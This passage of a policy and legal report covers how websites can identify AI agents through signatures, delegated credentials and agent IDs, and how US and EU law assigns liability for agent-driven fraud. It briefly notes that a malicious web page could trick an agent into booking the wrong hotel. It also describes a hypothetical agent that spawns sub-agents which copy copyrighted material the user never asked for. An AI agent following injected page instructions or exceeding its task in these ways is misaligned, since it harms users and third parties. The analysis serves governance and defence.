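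Signing is easiest for agents that run on their developer's servers. A private key stored on every user's laptop would soon leak, so an agent in the user's browser would probably need its developer's servers to sign each request. That is feasible for a product like Comet, which already contacts those servers at each step, but would be harder for a free program that people run without any company's help.

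### Showing whom an agent acts for

A shop may want to know more than which company built an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) proposes three further kinds of information. **Identity binding** links an agent to a person or company that can be held accountable for what it does, as a licence plate links a car to its owner. **Certification** gives assurance about facts such as which tools the agent can use. An **agent ID** identifies one running copy of an agent and includes its certificates.

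If an agent tries stolen cards at a shop, an agent ID could let the shop block that copy of the agent and keep serving the product's other users. If the signature named only the developer, the shop would have to block every copy or none.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the user's permission. Its design builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the systems behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google", and uses three digital tokens. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and one records what the user has allowed the agent to do.

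For a hotel booking, the third token might let the agent book one room for up to $200 a night until Friday. The hotel would check the token before accepting the order, and the user could cancel it at any time. The token is safer than a password, which would let the agent do anything the user can do. But people give vague instructions, so South and colleagues suggest turning the user's words into precise limits that the user can review.

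| Evidence | What it can tell a shop | What the shop still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth signature | Which operator's key signed the request | Who the user is and whether they agreed |
| Delegated credential | What a user has allowed the agent to do | Whether the agent is doing what the user meant |
| Agent ID | Which copy of the agent is visiting, and its certificates | Whether the organisation that certified it was careful |
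| Identity binding | That a real person or company can answer for the agent | Whether that party is legally liable |

An agent with permission to act can still behave badly. A malicious web page could trick it into booking the wrong hotel while staying within the user's limits. A criminal can also give an agent valid permission to use the criminal's own account.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an agent had access, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose registering each agent to an identified person or company, under legal terms that software checks whenever the agent acts. This would help a supplier whose system accepted a large order from a customer's agent, but it seems excessive for someone who uses an agent to compare shoe prices.

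### Standards and adoption

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. In May 2025, Meunier (2025) introduced the first versions to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, and the IETF then formed a working group. According to *web-bot-auth*, the group was supposed to submit finished specifications for approval by April 30, 2026. In September it was still on the first official version of its main draft.

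That draft doesn't cover delegation, so a website that supports the draft would still need another way to check that the user had authorized the agent. The IETF is also considering a "Signature Agent Card", in which an operator would state its agent's purpose and how many requests to expect (IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (2026)). A site could then compare the agent's behavior with what its operator stated.

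The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme on AI agents in early 2026. Its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how companies should identify agents and control what they may access. NIST's work could shape what large organisations buy, but websites and developers do not have to follow it.

Some large companies already support signed agent requests. OpenAI was signing ChatGPT agent's requests in August 2025, and Cloudflare checks such signatures for its customers. Amazon's cloud service has offered signing to developers who use its hosted browser, and Visa has built a system for shopping agents on Web Bot Auth. If ChatGPT agent still signs all its requests, it makes so many that signed requests may already be a noticeable share of bot traffic. Meunier and Major note that most web requests carry no signature.

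Delegated credentials are less established on the open web than within companies. Blycha and colleagues list several products that companies use to manage agents' identities, such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. A company can require its own agents to use one. An ordinary shop has no such control over its customers' agents, and Chan and colleagues point out that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them.

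### A few companies could decide who uses the web

If most websites let a few CDNs choose which agents to trust, those companies could shut a developer out of much of the web. Lee and Becker call losing trusted status across Cloudflare's network "a deterrent with teeth". Cloudflare is in a particularly strong position because it helped write the signing standard, keeps a directory of known bots and sells the tools that block them.

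Defenders can reply that Cloudflare's customers make the final decision, since they can change the defaults or switch to another CDN. Websites can also check signatures without Cloudflare, and developers can publish a key without asking permission. An open standard should therefore make websites less dependent on any one company's private list.

This reply is right about the protocol but too optimistic about small developers. Cloudflare abandoned its plan to block Googlebot, which site owners need to get visitors from Google, but few would complain if it blocked a new search engine or an unfamiliar shopping agent. A new search engine could avoid the four conditions by using separate crawlers for search and training, but it would still depend on Cloudflare to classify them correctly.

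Cloudflare also sets these conditions without any public procedure. In June 2026, Britain's competition regulator legally required Google to let publishers opt out of AI summaries. Two months later, Cloudflare made a similar opt-out one of its four conditions and announced it in a blog post. The condition may well be good for publishers, but a company that disagreed with Cloudflare would have no regulator to answer its objections.

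Infrastructure providers would reduce this problem if they published their grounds for removal, gave advance notice and offered an independent appeal. Cloudflare could still block an active attack immediately, but it would have had to let Perplexity respond before removing it from the verified bots list.

### Anonymity and small developers

People can read most websites without giving their names. Meunier and Major accept that signatures reduce anonymity, and say that an agent that is not meant to identify itself should not use their protocol. They advise operators not to tie a key to an individual person. If thousands of people use the same signed product, the signature alone does not identify which of them sent the agent.

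That protection is weaker for someone who writes their own agent, since a key with only one user identifies that user on every site. Agent IDs could have the same effect if each copy of an agent used the same ID everywhere. Chan and colleagues suggest that an ID could reveal only that a real person is responsible, while a trusted intermediary kept the person's name in case a court needed it. This would hide the name from the website, but the intermediary might leak it or have to hand it over to a government.

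Anonymous agents may also lose access to some sites. Meunier and Major insist that a missing signature isn't evidence of bad intent, but a site owner under attack may block all unsigned agents anyway. Lee and Becker acknowledge that their approach may not work for people who need to stay anonymous. They suggest that companies explore private rate limiting, which would let a site limit how often someone visits without learning who they are.

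Signatures could help small developers because creating a key costs almost nothing, while buying a dedicated block of network addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge. But a key only makes a developer recognisable, which is useful to OpenAI because websites already know it. Websites won't know a student at first, and if they admit only developers they know, the student can never build a reputation.

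Sites could instead let unknown signed agents make a few low-risk requests, such as reading public pages, and raise each agent's limit as it builds a record of good behavior. A fraudster could exploit this by creating many keys, so the starting limit would have to be low, and sites might also have to cap the total number of requests from all new keys.

### Why signatures help when abusers don't sign

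An agent that tests stolen cards has no reason to identify itself, but signatures can still help a website avoid blocking legitimate visitors. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 sessions, the site's detector flagged 9,500 abusive sessions and 19,800 legitimate ones. Suppose half of those legitimate sessions came from signed agents whose developers the site trusts. If the site let them through, it would wrongly block 9,900 sessions instead of 19,800, and the share of blocked sessions that were abusive would rise from 32 to 49 percent.

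Some abusers would also get through, because they use the same trusted products. If a tenth of the flagged abusive sessions came from signed agents, the site would stop 8,550 abusive sessions instead of 9,500. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the extra 950 sessions could do. A news site might accept the risk, while a bank would probably keep checking signed agents too.

The number of abusers who get through also depends on how well each developer polices its own customers. A website can use an agent's signature to identify the developer and send it a complaint. The developer can then look up the task, ban the account and check whether the same person attacked other sites. If the developer ignores complaints, websites can stop trusting its signature, which would hurt its business far more than losing one abusive customer.

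## Should the law make intermediaries liable for agent abuse?

Blocking an agent does not repay anyone it has already defrauded. Victims who cannot find the person who sent it may want to sue a company that could have stopped it. The main obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in the United States and the Digital Services Act (DSA) in the European Union. Both laws limit companies' liability for what other people do. Where neither law protects the company, a victim still has to show that it broke some other law, for instance by being negligent.

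### What Section 230 protects

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, partly in response to two court decisions in New York. In 1991, a federal court ruled that CompuServe was not responsible for content it carried but did not review. In 1995, a state court held that Prodigy, which filtered its message boards, was responsible for what its filters missed. A service that tried to remove harmful posts therefore faced more legal risk than one that ignored them.

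The U.S. Code's *47 USCS § 230* contains three protections:

- **Other people's content, (c)(1).** Courts may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.
- **Removal, (c)(2)(A).** A service is not liable for restricting access, in good faith, to material it considers obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".
- **Filtering tools, (c)(2)(B).** A service is not liable for giving others the technical means to restrict access to such material.

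In practice, (c)(1) covers some removals too. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* cites *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), in which a federal appeals court barred lawsuits over a service's decision to "publish, withdraw, postpone or alter content". An anonymous AOL user had posted offensive T-shirt advertisements with Kenneth Zeran's phone number, and Zeran received death threats. The court protected AOL even though Zeran had complained to the company. It reasoned that if a complaint could make a service liable, services would delete whatever anyone complained about.

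Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so prosecutors could still charge a service that knowingly took part in a fraud.

### When a competitor does the blocking

Two Ninth Circuit cases show how far the law protects companies that block software. Zango offered free videos and games to people who installed programs that showed them advertisements. Kaspersky's security software classed those programs as adware. Zango said the software disabled parts of them and blocked new installations. In *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009), the court held that Section 230(c)(2)(B) protected Kaspersky, which counted as an online service because its customers downloaded updates from its servers.

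One of the judges, Raymond Fisher, agreed with the result but worried about "anticompetitive blocking", according to the law firm Cooley. He warned that without some requirement of good faith or user choice, the law might protect conduct that Congress never meant to protect.

The Ninth Circuit considered that problem in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019). The two companies sold competing security software, and for eight years neither flagged the other's products. In late 2016, Malwarebytes changed its criteria to cover programs that users did not seem to like, and its software immediately began flagging Enigma's most popular products as threats. The court held that Section 230 does not protect a company that blocks a rival's software for anticompetitive reasons. It decided only that Enigma's allegations were enough for the case to continue, not that Malwarebytes had acted for those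 reasons. One judge dissented because the law's wording contains no such limit.

The security company ESET (2020) told the Supreme Court that this ruling would discourage companies from building strong filters. The same concern applies to agents. If a platform blocks an abusive agent built by a competitor, the competitor can always allege that the platform did so to suppress competition, and the platform may have to pay for a long lawsuit to prove otherwise.

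A CDN that supplies websites with a bot filter resembles Kaspersky, so Section 230(c)(2)(B) probably protects it. Using AI to decide what to filter should not change that. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) cites a 2024 ruling that X kept its Section 230 protection when it used AI to moderate content.

Subsection (c)(2) less clearly protects a shop that refuses to let an agent read its pages. The clause covers restricting access to objectionable material, and the shop objects to the visitor rather than to its own pages. But the shop may not need the protection, since American law rarely requires it to serve an agent. *Enigma* matters more for a company like Amazon, which offers its own shopping agent and blocks others. If a rival had a valid claim against Amazon, such as unfair competition, Amazon might be unable to use (c)(2) to end the case early.

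### Are sites liable for what agents post?

A forum probably has the same protection for an agent's posts as for a person's. Section 230(c)(1) applies when another "information content provider" supplied the post, meaning any person or entity responsible, even in part, for creating it. The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's agent a tool, not a person, but the user who sends an agent and the company that builds it both fit the definition, so someone other than the forum still provided the post.

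A site can lose this protection if it helps write the content. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) compares two decisions that a California federal judge issued on the same day in March 2026. Both concerned advertisements for fraudulent investments that ran on Meta's platforms. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the judge held that Section 230 barred the claim. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI advertising tool had written some of the false statements, and the judge let the case continue.

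Meta won *Bouck* anyway in June, when the judge dismissed the case because federal law blocks this type of state-law claim over securities. But the March ruling should worry a marketplace that offers sellers an AI tool for improving their listings, because the marketplace may count as a co-author of any false claim the tool adds.

Courts also disagree about recommendations. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that TikTok's choice of videos for a child could be TikTok's own product, while a New York court held in 2025 that Section 230 protects recommendation algorithms. If more courts adopt the first view, a social network could be liable for promoting an agent's fraudulent post but not for hosting it.

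Some plaintiffs avoid Section 230 by suing over a site's design instead of its content. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* reports that in April 2026 the state's highest court allowed such a case over Instagram's effects on children. A buyer defrauded by an agent might similarly argue that a marketplace was negligent to let one person open thousands of accounts. The marketplace would reply that the accounts did harm only through what they posted, so the claim is about content. That reply seems at least as convincing as the buyer's argument.

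Even a site that should win may now have to spend more on its defence. In *California v. Meta* (August 2026), the Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defence. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) argues that the decision makes it harder for services of every size to get lawsuits dismissed early.

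### Are developers liable for what their agents do?

Section 230 probably gives less protection to the company whose model writes the post. A February 2026 article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, said that no court had explicitly applied Section 230 to the output of generative AI. The article is not neutral, because its author represents Robby Starbuck, an activist who is suing Google, alleging that its chatbots accused him of made-up crimes.

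But AI companies have been reluctant to rely on Section 230. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI had not raised it in a lawsuit over harm allegedly caused by its chatbot. Google did not include it among its three grounds for dismissal in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court case. The companies may doubt that the defence would work, or may not want to risk a ruling that rejects it.

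Developers have a stronger argument for protection when the user contributed more of the content. If a fraudster dictates a false listing word for word and the agent only posts it, the developer has done little more than an email service would. But if the fraudster only says "sell cameras" and the agent invents the rest, the developer's model has written the false statements. Many cases will fall in between. According to Reason magazine, Goldman has suggested that the law could end up treating the model and its user as co-creators, a status with no clear precedent. The legal scholar Jess Miers told the magazine that liability is hard to justify when a user deliberately gets around a company's reasonable safeguards.

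A court may soon have to address the question. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes a case against xAI by three teenagers who say its chatbot turned their photos into sexual images.

Much of what abusive agents do isn't publishing. If an agent empties a customer's bank account, the customer's complaint is about a theft, and Section 230(c)(1) seems to have little to do with that.

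Ordinary law can still protect a developer that cannot rely on Section 230. Quinn Emanuel notes that OpenAI defeated a defamation claim in Georgia in 2025, partly because ChatGPT warned users that it could be wrong. Google has not yet defeated Starbuck's defamation claim. His lawyers say they sent Google's legal department two warnings before any of the statements in the lawsuit appeared, and the judge ruled in July 2026 that these warnings could help show that Google knew its products were producing falsehoods. A developer that ignores a detailed warning about an abusive agent could face a similar argument.

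An agent's independence makes fault harder to prove. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user didn't ask for that, and the developer can say it sells a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to look for human fault in the goals the agent pursues, what it can predict and what safeguards it has. In a case about fraudulent listings, a court could ask whether the developer limited how many accounts one customer's agent could open.

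### How the DSA divides up online services

The DSA has applied in full since February 2024. It protects three kinds of service, with stricter conditions for those that have more control over the content:

- **Conduits (Article 4)** carry data or provide access to a network. They are not liable for what passes through if they do not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change its contents.
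- **Caches (Article 5)** keep temporary copies to make delivery faster or more secure. They must leave the content unchanged. They must also delete a copy quickly once they learn that the original is gone or that an authority has ordered its removal.
- **Hosts (Article 6)** store information for their users. They are not liable for illegal content they don't know about, or that they remove quickly once they do.

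Under Article 7, a service does not lose its protection merely because it looks for illegal content in good faith, which solves the problem Prodigy had in 1995. Article 8 prevents governments from requiring services to monitor everything they carry or store.

| Company | Likely category | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Social network | Host | Whether it promoted a post so actively that it was no longer neutral |
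| CDN | Cache | Whether it also stores websites permanently, which would make it a host |
| Agent provider | Host for files that users upload | Probably no protection for what the agent writes or does |

The DSA's preamble lists CDNs as an example of caching services, but a CDN that serves fake prices to suspected bots would be supplying its own content, which the liability exemption for caching in Article 5 does not cover.

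Two publishers sued Google in Munich because its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, linked them to fraud. PPC Land reports that Google claimed protection under Articles 4 to 6 of the DSA. In May 2026, the regional court rejected that defence because Google's own system had generated the text. Some of the false claims did not appear in any of the web pages that the summary cited, so the publishers would have had nobody to sue over them if Google were not responsible. The ruling is preliminary, and Google can appeal. The court's reasoning would apply even more clearly to an agent that writes a fraudulent listing from a short instruction.

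### Notices and systemic risks

Article 16 requires every host to let people report illegal content. A notice should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location. If a careful host could tell from the notice that the content is illegal without detailed legal analysis, the host is treated as knowing about it and must act quickly or risk losing its protection from liability. Article 22 requires online platforms to prioritise notices from "trusted flaggers", which are expert organisations approved by a national regulator.

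Article 34 also requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society, such as the spread of illegal content. They must consider how "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service" affects those risks. That wording covers agents that run networks of fake accounts. Article 35 requires these services to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures in response. They could, for example, limit how quickly new accounts can post.

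The European Commission can fine these services up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. Its first fine under the DSA, in December 2025, was €120 million against X. One of X's violations was selling its blue checkmark without meaningfully checking who the buyers were, so users could mistake a fake account for a verified one. In June 2025, the Commission also preliminarily found that malicious traders could manipulate the moderation systems of the marketplace AliExpress. Both cases concerned weaknesses that AI agents could exploit on a larger scale, though neither case was about agents.

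### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act regulates AI companies directly. Providers of general-purpose models must document their models and give information to companies that build on them. Providers of the most powerful models must also test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

But the Act was not written with agents in mind. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that it gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse. A code of practice for model providers goes much further, with extensive measures against misuse, but it is voluntary. Most of the Act's other duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education or the courts, and many agents will not qualify. In June 2026, the EU delayed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

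The Act does little for individual victims. In the Munich case, the court noted that the relevant provisions only let the publishers complain to a regulator. The publishers had to use German civil law to stop Google from repeating the claims.

### A worked example: 5,000 fake sellers

Suppose a fraudster tells an agent to sell cameras that do not exist. The agent opens 5,000 accounts on a large marketplace and posts one listing from each. By the time one buyer reports a listing to the marketplace, 300 buyers have paid $200 each, for a total loss of $60,000.

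| Party | US, before notice | US, after notice | EU, before notice | EU, after notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Marketplace | Probably not liable | Probably not liable | Probably not liable if it checked sellers properly | May be liable for listings it leaves up |
| CDN | Probably not liable | Probably not liable | Probably not liable | Probably not liable |
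| Agent's developer | Probably not liable | May be liable if it knows and keeps serving the fraudster | Probably not liable | May be liable if it knows and keeps serving the fraudster |

In the United States, Section 230 would probably bar the buyers' main claims against the marketplace. In *Gentry v. eBay* (2002), a California court rejected claims over forged sports autographs because the sellers had supplied the false descriptions. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports a similar result for fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in Google's Play Store, although the judge let the plaintiffs revise their complaint. Under *Zeran*, the marketplace would keep its protection even if it ignored the buyer's report. The buyers would have a better claim if the marketplace had promised refunds or if its own AI tool had written the listings.

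A separate US law, the INFORM Consumers Act, makes marketplaces verify the identities of sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue over a year. The agent spreads the fraud across 5,000 accounts, which keeps each account far below that threshold.

In the EU, Article 30 of the DSA requires all but the smallest marketplaces to collect traders' names, addresses and payment details, and to try to check them, before letting them sell. The rule has no minimum number of sales, so it could stop the fraud at the start. But it applies only to businesses, and the agent could claim that each account belongs to a private person selling used goods.

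Once the buyer complains, the marketplace must act quickly on the reported listing. Its duty toward the other 4,999 is less clear. The notice identifies only one listing, and Article 8 rules out a general duty to search for more. But if all 5,000 use the same photograph and description, a marketplace that has noticed the pattern could hardly claim to know about just one. A court could also order it to remove the copies. In 2019, the EU's highest court allowed a similar order against Facebook over copies of a defamatory post.

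Acting late would not necessarily make the marketplace liable for the whole loss. If 20 more people bought cameras after it should have removed the listings, those buyers could claim $4,000, but the first 300 buyers would probably still have to pursue the fraudster. The first 300 might also have a claim against the marketplace if it had failed to check its traders, because Article 54 lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the DSA.

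**The CDN** delivers the marketplace's pages but cannot remove a seller's account. Blocking the whole marketplace would stop the fraud, but it would also stop every honest sale. The CDN has little control over this harm, so both legal systems sensibly don't hold it liable.

To hold the agent's developer liable for fraud that happened before anyone complained, the buyers would have to show that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution, such as limiting how many accounts its agent could open. They would have a stronger case if the marketplace sent the developer evidence of the fraud and the developer kept serving the fraudster.

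European buyers would get little help from the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, but it covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, not money lost to fraud. If the fraudster ran an open-weight model at home, there might be no developer to notify.

### Does liability make companies more careful?

Complaints alone do not always get a response. In the Munich case, the publishers sent Google a formal letter on February 2, 2026, and a search eight days later still produced much the same claims. Google now faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it violates the court's order. A marketplace has less reason to hire people to read fraud reports if it can ignore them without paying for the consequences. Weak incentives of this kind are one of Kraakman's conditions for making a gatekeeper liable.

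But liability can also cause the overblocking that Hamdani feared. Suppose the marketplace must pay $200 if it leaves up a reported listing that turns out to be fraudulent, and loses a $5 commission if it removes an honest one. If *p* is the probability of fraud, removing the listing is cheaper when:

**200p > 5(1 − p)**

This is true whenever *p* is above about 2.4 percent, so the marketplace would remove a listing that was 97 percent likely to be honest. If a wrongful removal also costs the seller $50 in profit, removing the listing would benefit society only if the chance of fraud were above about 22 percent. These figures are invented.

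There is some evidence that people exploit platforms' readiness to remove content. PPC Land reports that German businesses have systematically used the DSA's procedures to get critical reviews removed. Agents could make the problem worse, since a dishonest seller could use one to send thousands of plausible complaints about competitors.

The DSA has some safeguards. Online platforms must suspend people who frequently send unfounded notices. Hosts usually have to give reasons when they remove content, and users of all but the smallest platforms can appeal to the platform and then to an independent dispute body. Hosts do not have to explain the removal of "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so the marketplace would not have to send the fraudster 5,000 explanations, but an honest seller mistaken for part of the fraud might not get an explanation either.

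Liability that depends on knowledge can also reward companies for not looking. In *Bouck*, Meta argued that software had reviewed the advertisements, so nobody at the company had seen how suspicious they were. The judge replied that Meta had chosen to use software and could not plead ignorance because of that choice. Goldman objects that the judge did not seriously consider when a machine "knows" something. Companies might scan less if every automated scan counted as knowledge, but if none did, they could avoid liability by removing people from the review process. Requiring companies to act after a specific, well-supported notice avoids most of this difficulty, because the notice shows what the company knew.

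The United States has adopted that approach for one kind of content. Under the Take It Down Act of 2025, platforms must remove sexual images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC can penalise those that don't. Some senators want to go further. In 2023, Josh Hawley proposed removing Section 230 protection for generative AI, and in September 2025 he and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers for harm caused by defective products.

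EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on payment rules that would affect the camera fraud more directly. If a bank refunded the buyers, a platform that had known about the fraudulent listings and failed to remove them would have to repay the bank. Unlike most buyers who have lost $200, banks have the money and expertise to bring such claims.

Liability can also strengthen the largest companies. Cope notes that Meta can afford to defend itself in court, unlike many smaller services that host other people's posts. A small forum sued over an agent's post may have to settle or shut down, and a new agent developer may be unable to buy insurance. The DSA reduces this problem by exempting businesses with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover from many of its duties, including the duty to check traders. But an agent can open accounts on a hundred small marketplaces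 almost as easily as on one large one, so fraudsters may move to the sites with the fewest obligations and staff.

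## What can public agencies do that companies cannot?

If an agent defrauds a few buyers on each of a hundred small marketplaces, each marketplace may lose too little to justify a lawsuit. A prosecutor or regulator can bring one case covering all hundred. Agencies also have legal powers that companies lack, but they act slowly and pursue only a small share of the offences they hear about.

### Powers of the state

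| Power | Example | The nearest a company can come |
|---|---|---|
| Compelling records | The FTC can demand a ticket broker's emails before deciding whether to sue | Asking for them, or suing first |
| Seizing property | US authorities took more than $8.6 million in cryptocurrency in the Qakbot case | Freezing accounts on its own service |
| Fining | Verkada's $2.95 million penalty for unwanted email | Suing for its own losses |
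| Prosecuting | The men who created Mirai pleaded guilty | Giving evidence to the police |
| Cooperating across borders | Police in eight countries acted against Emotet | Sharing data with foreign companies |
| Acting for victims who cannot sue | States sued over small overcharges on concert tickets | Refunding its own customers |

The power to compel records is most useful for identifying who is behind an agent. A shop can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order an internet service provider to name the customer, but that takes money and a loss worth suing over. US investigators can get a customer's name, payment details and connection records with a subpoena. They generally need a warrant from a judge to read private messages, which probably include the instructions someone gave an agent.

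Agencies can also recover losses that are too small for each victim to pursue. In April 2026, a jury found that Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster, had broken competition law and overcharged fans by an average of $1.72 per ticket (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation Legal Tracker*). Few fans would hire a lawyer over $1.72, but 33 states and Washington, D.C., took the case to a verdict. Private class actions can also combine small claims, and ticket buyers have one pending against Live Nation, but lawyers rarely bring them against people who can't pay, including many operators of abusive agents.

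### Few staff, little live data

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, reporting losses of $16.6 billion. The FTC's work ranges from company mergers to misleading car advertisements. Its chairman told Congress in May 2025 that it had about 1,200 employees and planned to shrink to about 1,100. Agencies of this size can investigate only a few cases and hope the results deter other people. They also depend on others to report abuse. The Philadelphia police, for example, learned of the false murder tip from Anthropic.

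Borders slow public agencies further. An American subpoena has little force against a proxy company in a country that won't enforce it. The usual alternative is to ask the foreign government for help, but a US presidential review found in 2013 that foreign requests for American records took about ten months on average. Many hosts delete their logs long before that. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets investigators in approved countries and the United States send orders directly to each other's companies, but the United States has such agreements with only a few countries, including the United Kingdom and Australia.

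### The BOTS Act

The closest American precedent for a law against abusive agents is the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016. It forbids getting around the technical controls that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or keep its queue fair. It also forbids reselling tickets obtained that way if the reseller took part in the evasion, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it. The FTC and state attorneys general enforce the Act, but fans cannot sue under it.

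Under the Act, ticket companies therefore set the limits and try to block bots, while the state punishes people who get past those limits.

Agencies don't have to prove that the buyer was a bot. The FTC is suing Key Investment Group, a broker that used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts but denies using bots. In April 2026, a Maryland judge refused to dismiss the case (Koenig, 2026, *FTC's BOTS Suit Survives Because Law Not Just About Bots*). The judge held that the BOTS Act applies to "any person" (Music Business Worldwide, *Live Nation says court ruling against ticket broker supports the company’s bid*). This rule makes sense for AI agents too, because it is often hard to prove whether a person or an agent made the purchase.

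The FTC has rarely used the Act. It brought its first cases in January 2021, more than four years after the Act passed, against three New York brokers. The judgments totaled more than $31 million, but the brokers couldn't pay that much and the FTC settled for $3.7 million. In 2026, Koenig still described the KIG case as one of the agency's first over online ticketing. Penalties can also be small. A Georgia broker accused of hoarding tickets through intermediaries and proxies agreed to pay $300,000, according to Law360's *Ticket Broker Pays $300K To Settle Concert Resale Claims*.

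Ticketmaster claims it blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025, as Houghton (2026) reports in *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*. One broker can make millions of attempts, so this figure can't be compared directly with a count of lawsuits. But a handful of lawsuits in ten years could not have replaced the blocking.

### The FTC sues Ticketmaster

In September 2025, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster, alleging that it let brokers use software and multiple accounts to exceed ticket limits it was supposed to enforce, then collected $3.7 billion in resale fees from 2019 to 2024. According to PYMNTS, they also allege that Ticketmaster had known about the violations since at least 2018.

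Ticketmaster could profit from those violations because it also runs a resale marketplace. In a hypothetical example with a 25 percent fee on every sale, Ticketmaster would earn $25 when a fan buys a $100 ticket. If a broker buys the ticket instead and resells it on that marketplace for $200, Ticketmaster would earn another $50.

The FTC says company documents support its case. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the FTC alleges that Ticketmaster decided in 2021 not to use an outside identity-checking service because the technology was "too effective". KIG says Ticketmaster knew about and approved KIG's conduct, though KIG has an obvious reason to shift the blame. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

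Ticketmaster replies that it has spent more than $1 billion since 2010 fighting scalpers. That could be true even if the FTC is right, because a company may block bots that overload its site while tolerating brokers who buy quietly through many accounts.

Ticketmaster mainly argues that the BOTS Act protects ticket companies and does not apply to them. Godoy (2026), in *Ticketmaster seeks to end US FTC's ticket resale case*, reports that Ticketmaster reads the Act as covering only resellers. The company says that brokers, rather than Ticketmaster, sell the tickets on its marketplace. The FTC answers that Ticketmaster is responsible because it takes part in those sales.

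Ticketmaster also warns that the FTC's reading would punish companies for trying to limit purchases. A company that set no limits could never break the Act, because there would be nothing to evade. This is a flaw in the Act, but it matters less than Ticketmaster suggests. The FTC's theory depends on Ticketmaster's role in reselling the tickets, so a company that enforced its limits badly but resold nothing would face much less risk. Artists also demand some of the limits, so Ticketmaster may not be free to drop them.

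The case has moved slowly. The judge tentatively refused to dismiss it in February 2026, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Live Nation Entertainment, Inc. et al*, but did not issue the final ruling until September 28. That ruling let both the BOTS Act and deceptive-pricing claims continue and allowed the FTC to demand more internal records, as Houghton (2026) reports in *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*. On November 19, the FTC and the states asked the judge to strike out 10 of Ticketmaster's 12 defences. They want a trial in April 2028, about ten years after Ticketmaster allegedly learned of the violations, while Live Nation wants it that October.

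If the allegations are right, a platform failed as an enforcer because it earned money from abuse, and an agency took most of a decade to respond. Outsiders can't see why a platform leaves a filter weak, so no one but the agency could easily have exposed the failure. A shop that earns fees from AI agents could be tempted to tolerate abuse for the same reason.

### Politics and public scrutiny

An agency's priorities can change with the government. In March 2025, the president ordered the FTC to enforce the BOTS Act rigorously, and the agency sued KIG and Ticketmaster within six months.

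Political influence can also work in a company's favour. The Justice Department and the states were suing Live Nation over competition, but the department agreed to settle a week into the trial in March 2026. In October, Live Nation disclosed previously unreported contacts with the White House before the deal, including a call between President Trump and its chief executive. The disclosure doesn't show that the call affected the settlement, but the states are urging the judge to examine it.

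The public learned of the contacts because the law requires a judge to review such settlements and the company to disclose its lobbying over them. Anyone could comment on the deal for 60 days, and the states could continue without the Justice Department. The law requires no disclosure when a shop privately agrees to admit one company's agents and block another's.

### Two bills against disguised bots

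California passed a law in 2018 on bots that deal with people (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). In 2026, lawmakers proposed bills that would instead require bots to identify themselves to websites.

| | Federal Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sites protected | Any website or online service | News sources with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York |
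| What a bot must disclose | Its identity and purpose, including any use for AI | Its software, version and company, and every possible use of the content |
| What is banned | Failing to disclose, in a way likely to burden a site; or posing as a human for use with generative AI | Failing to disclose, in a way that would burden a news source or cause it economic harm |
| Maximum penalty | $53,000 per violation | $15,000 per day for each violation |
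| Who can sue | The FTC and the states | New York's attorney general |

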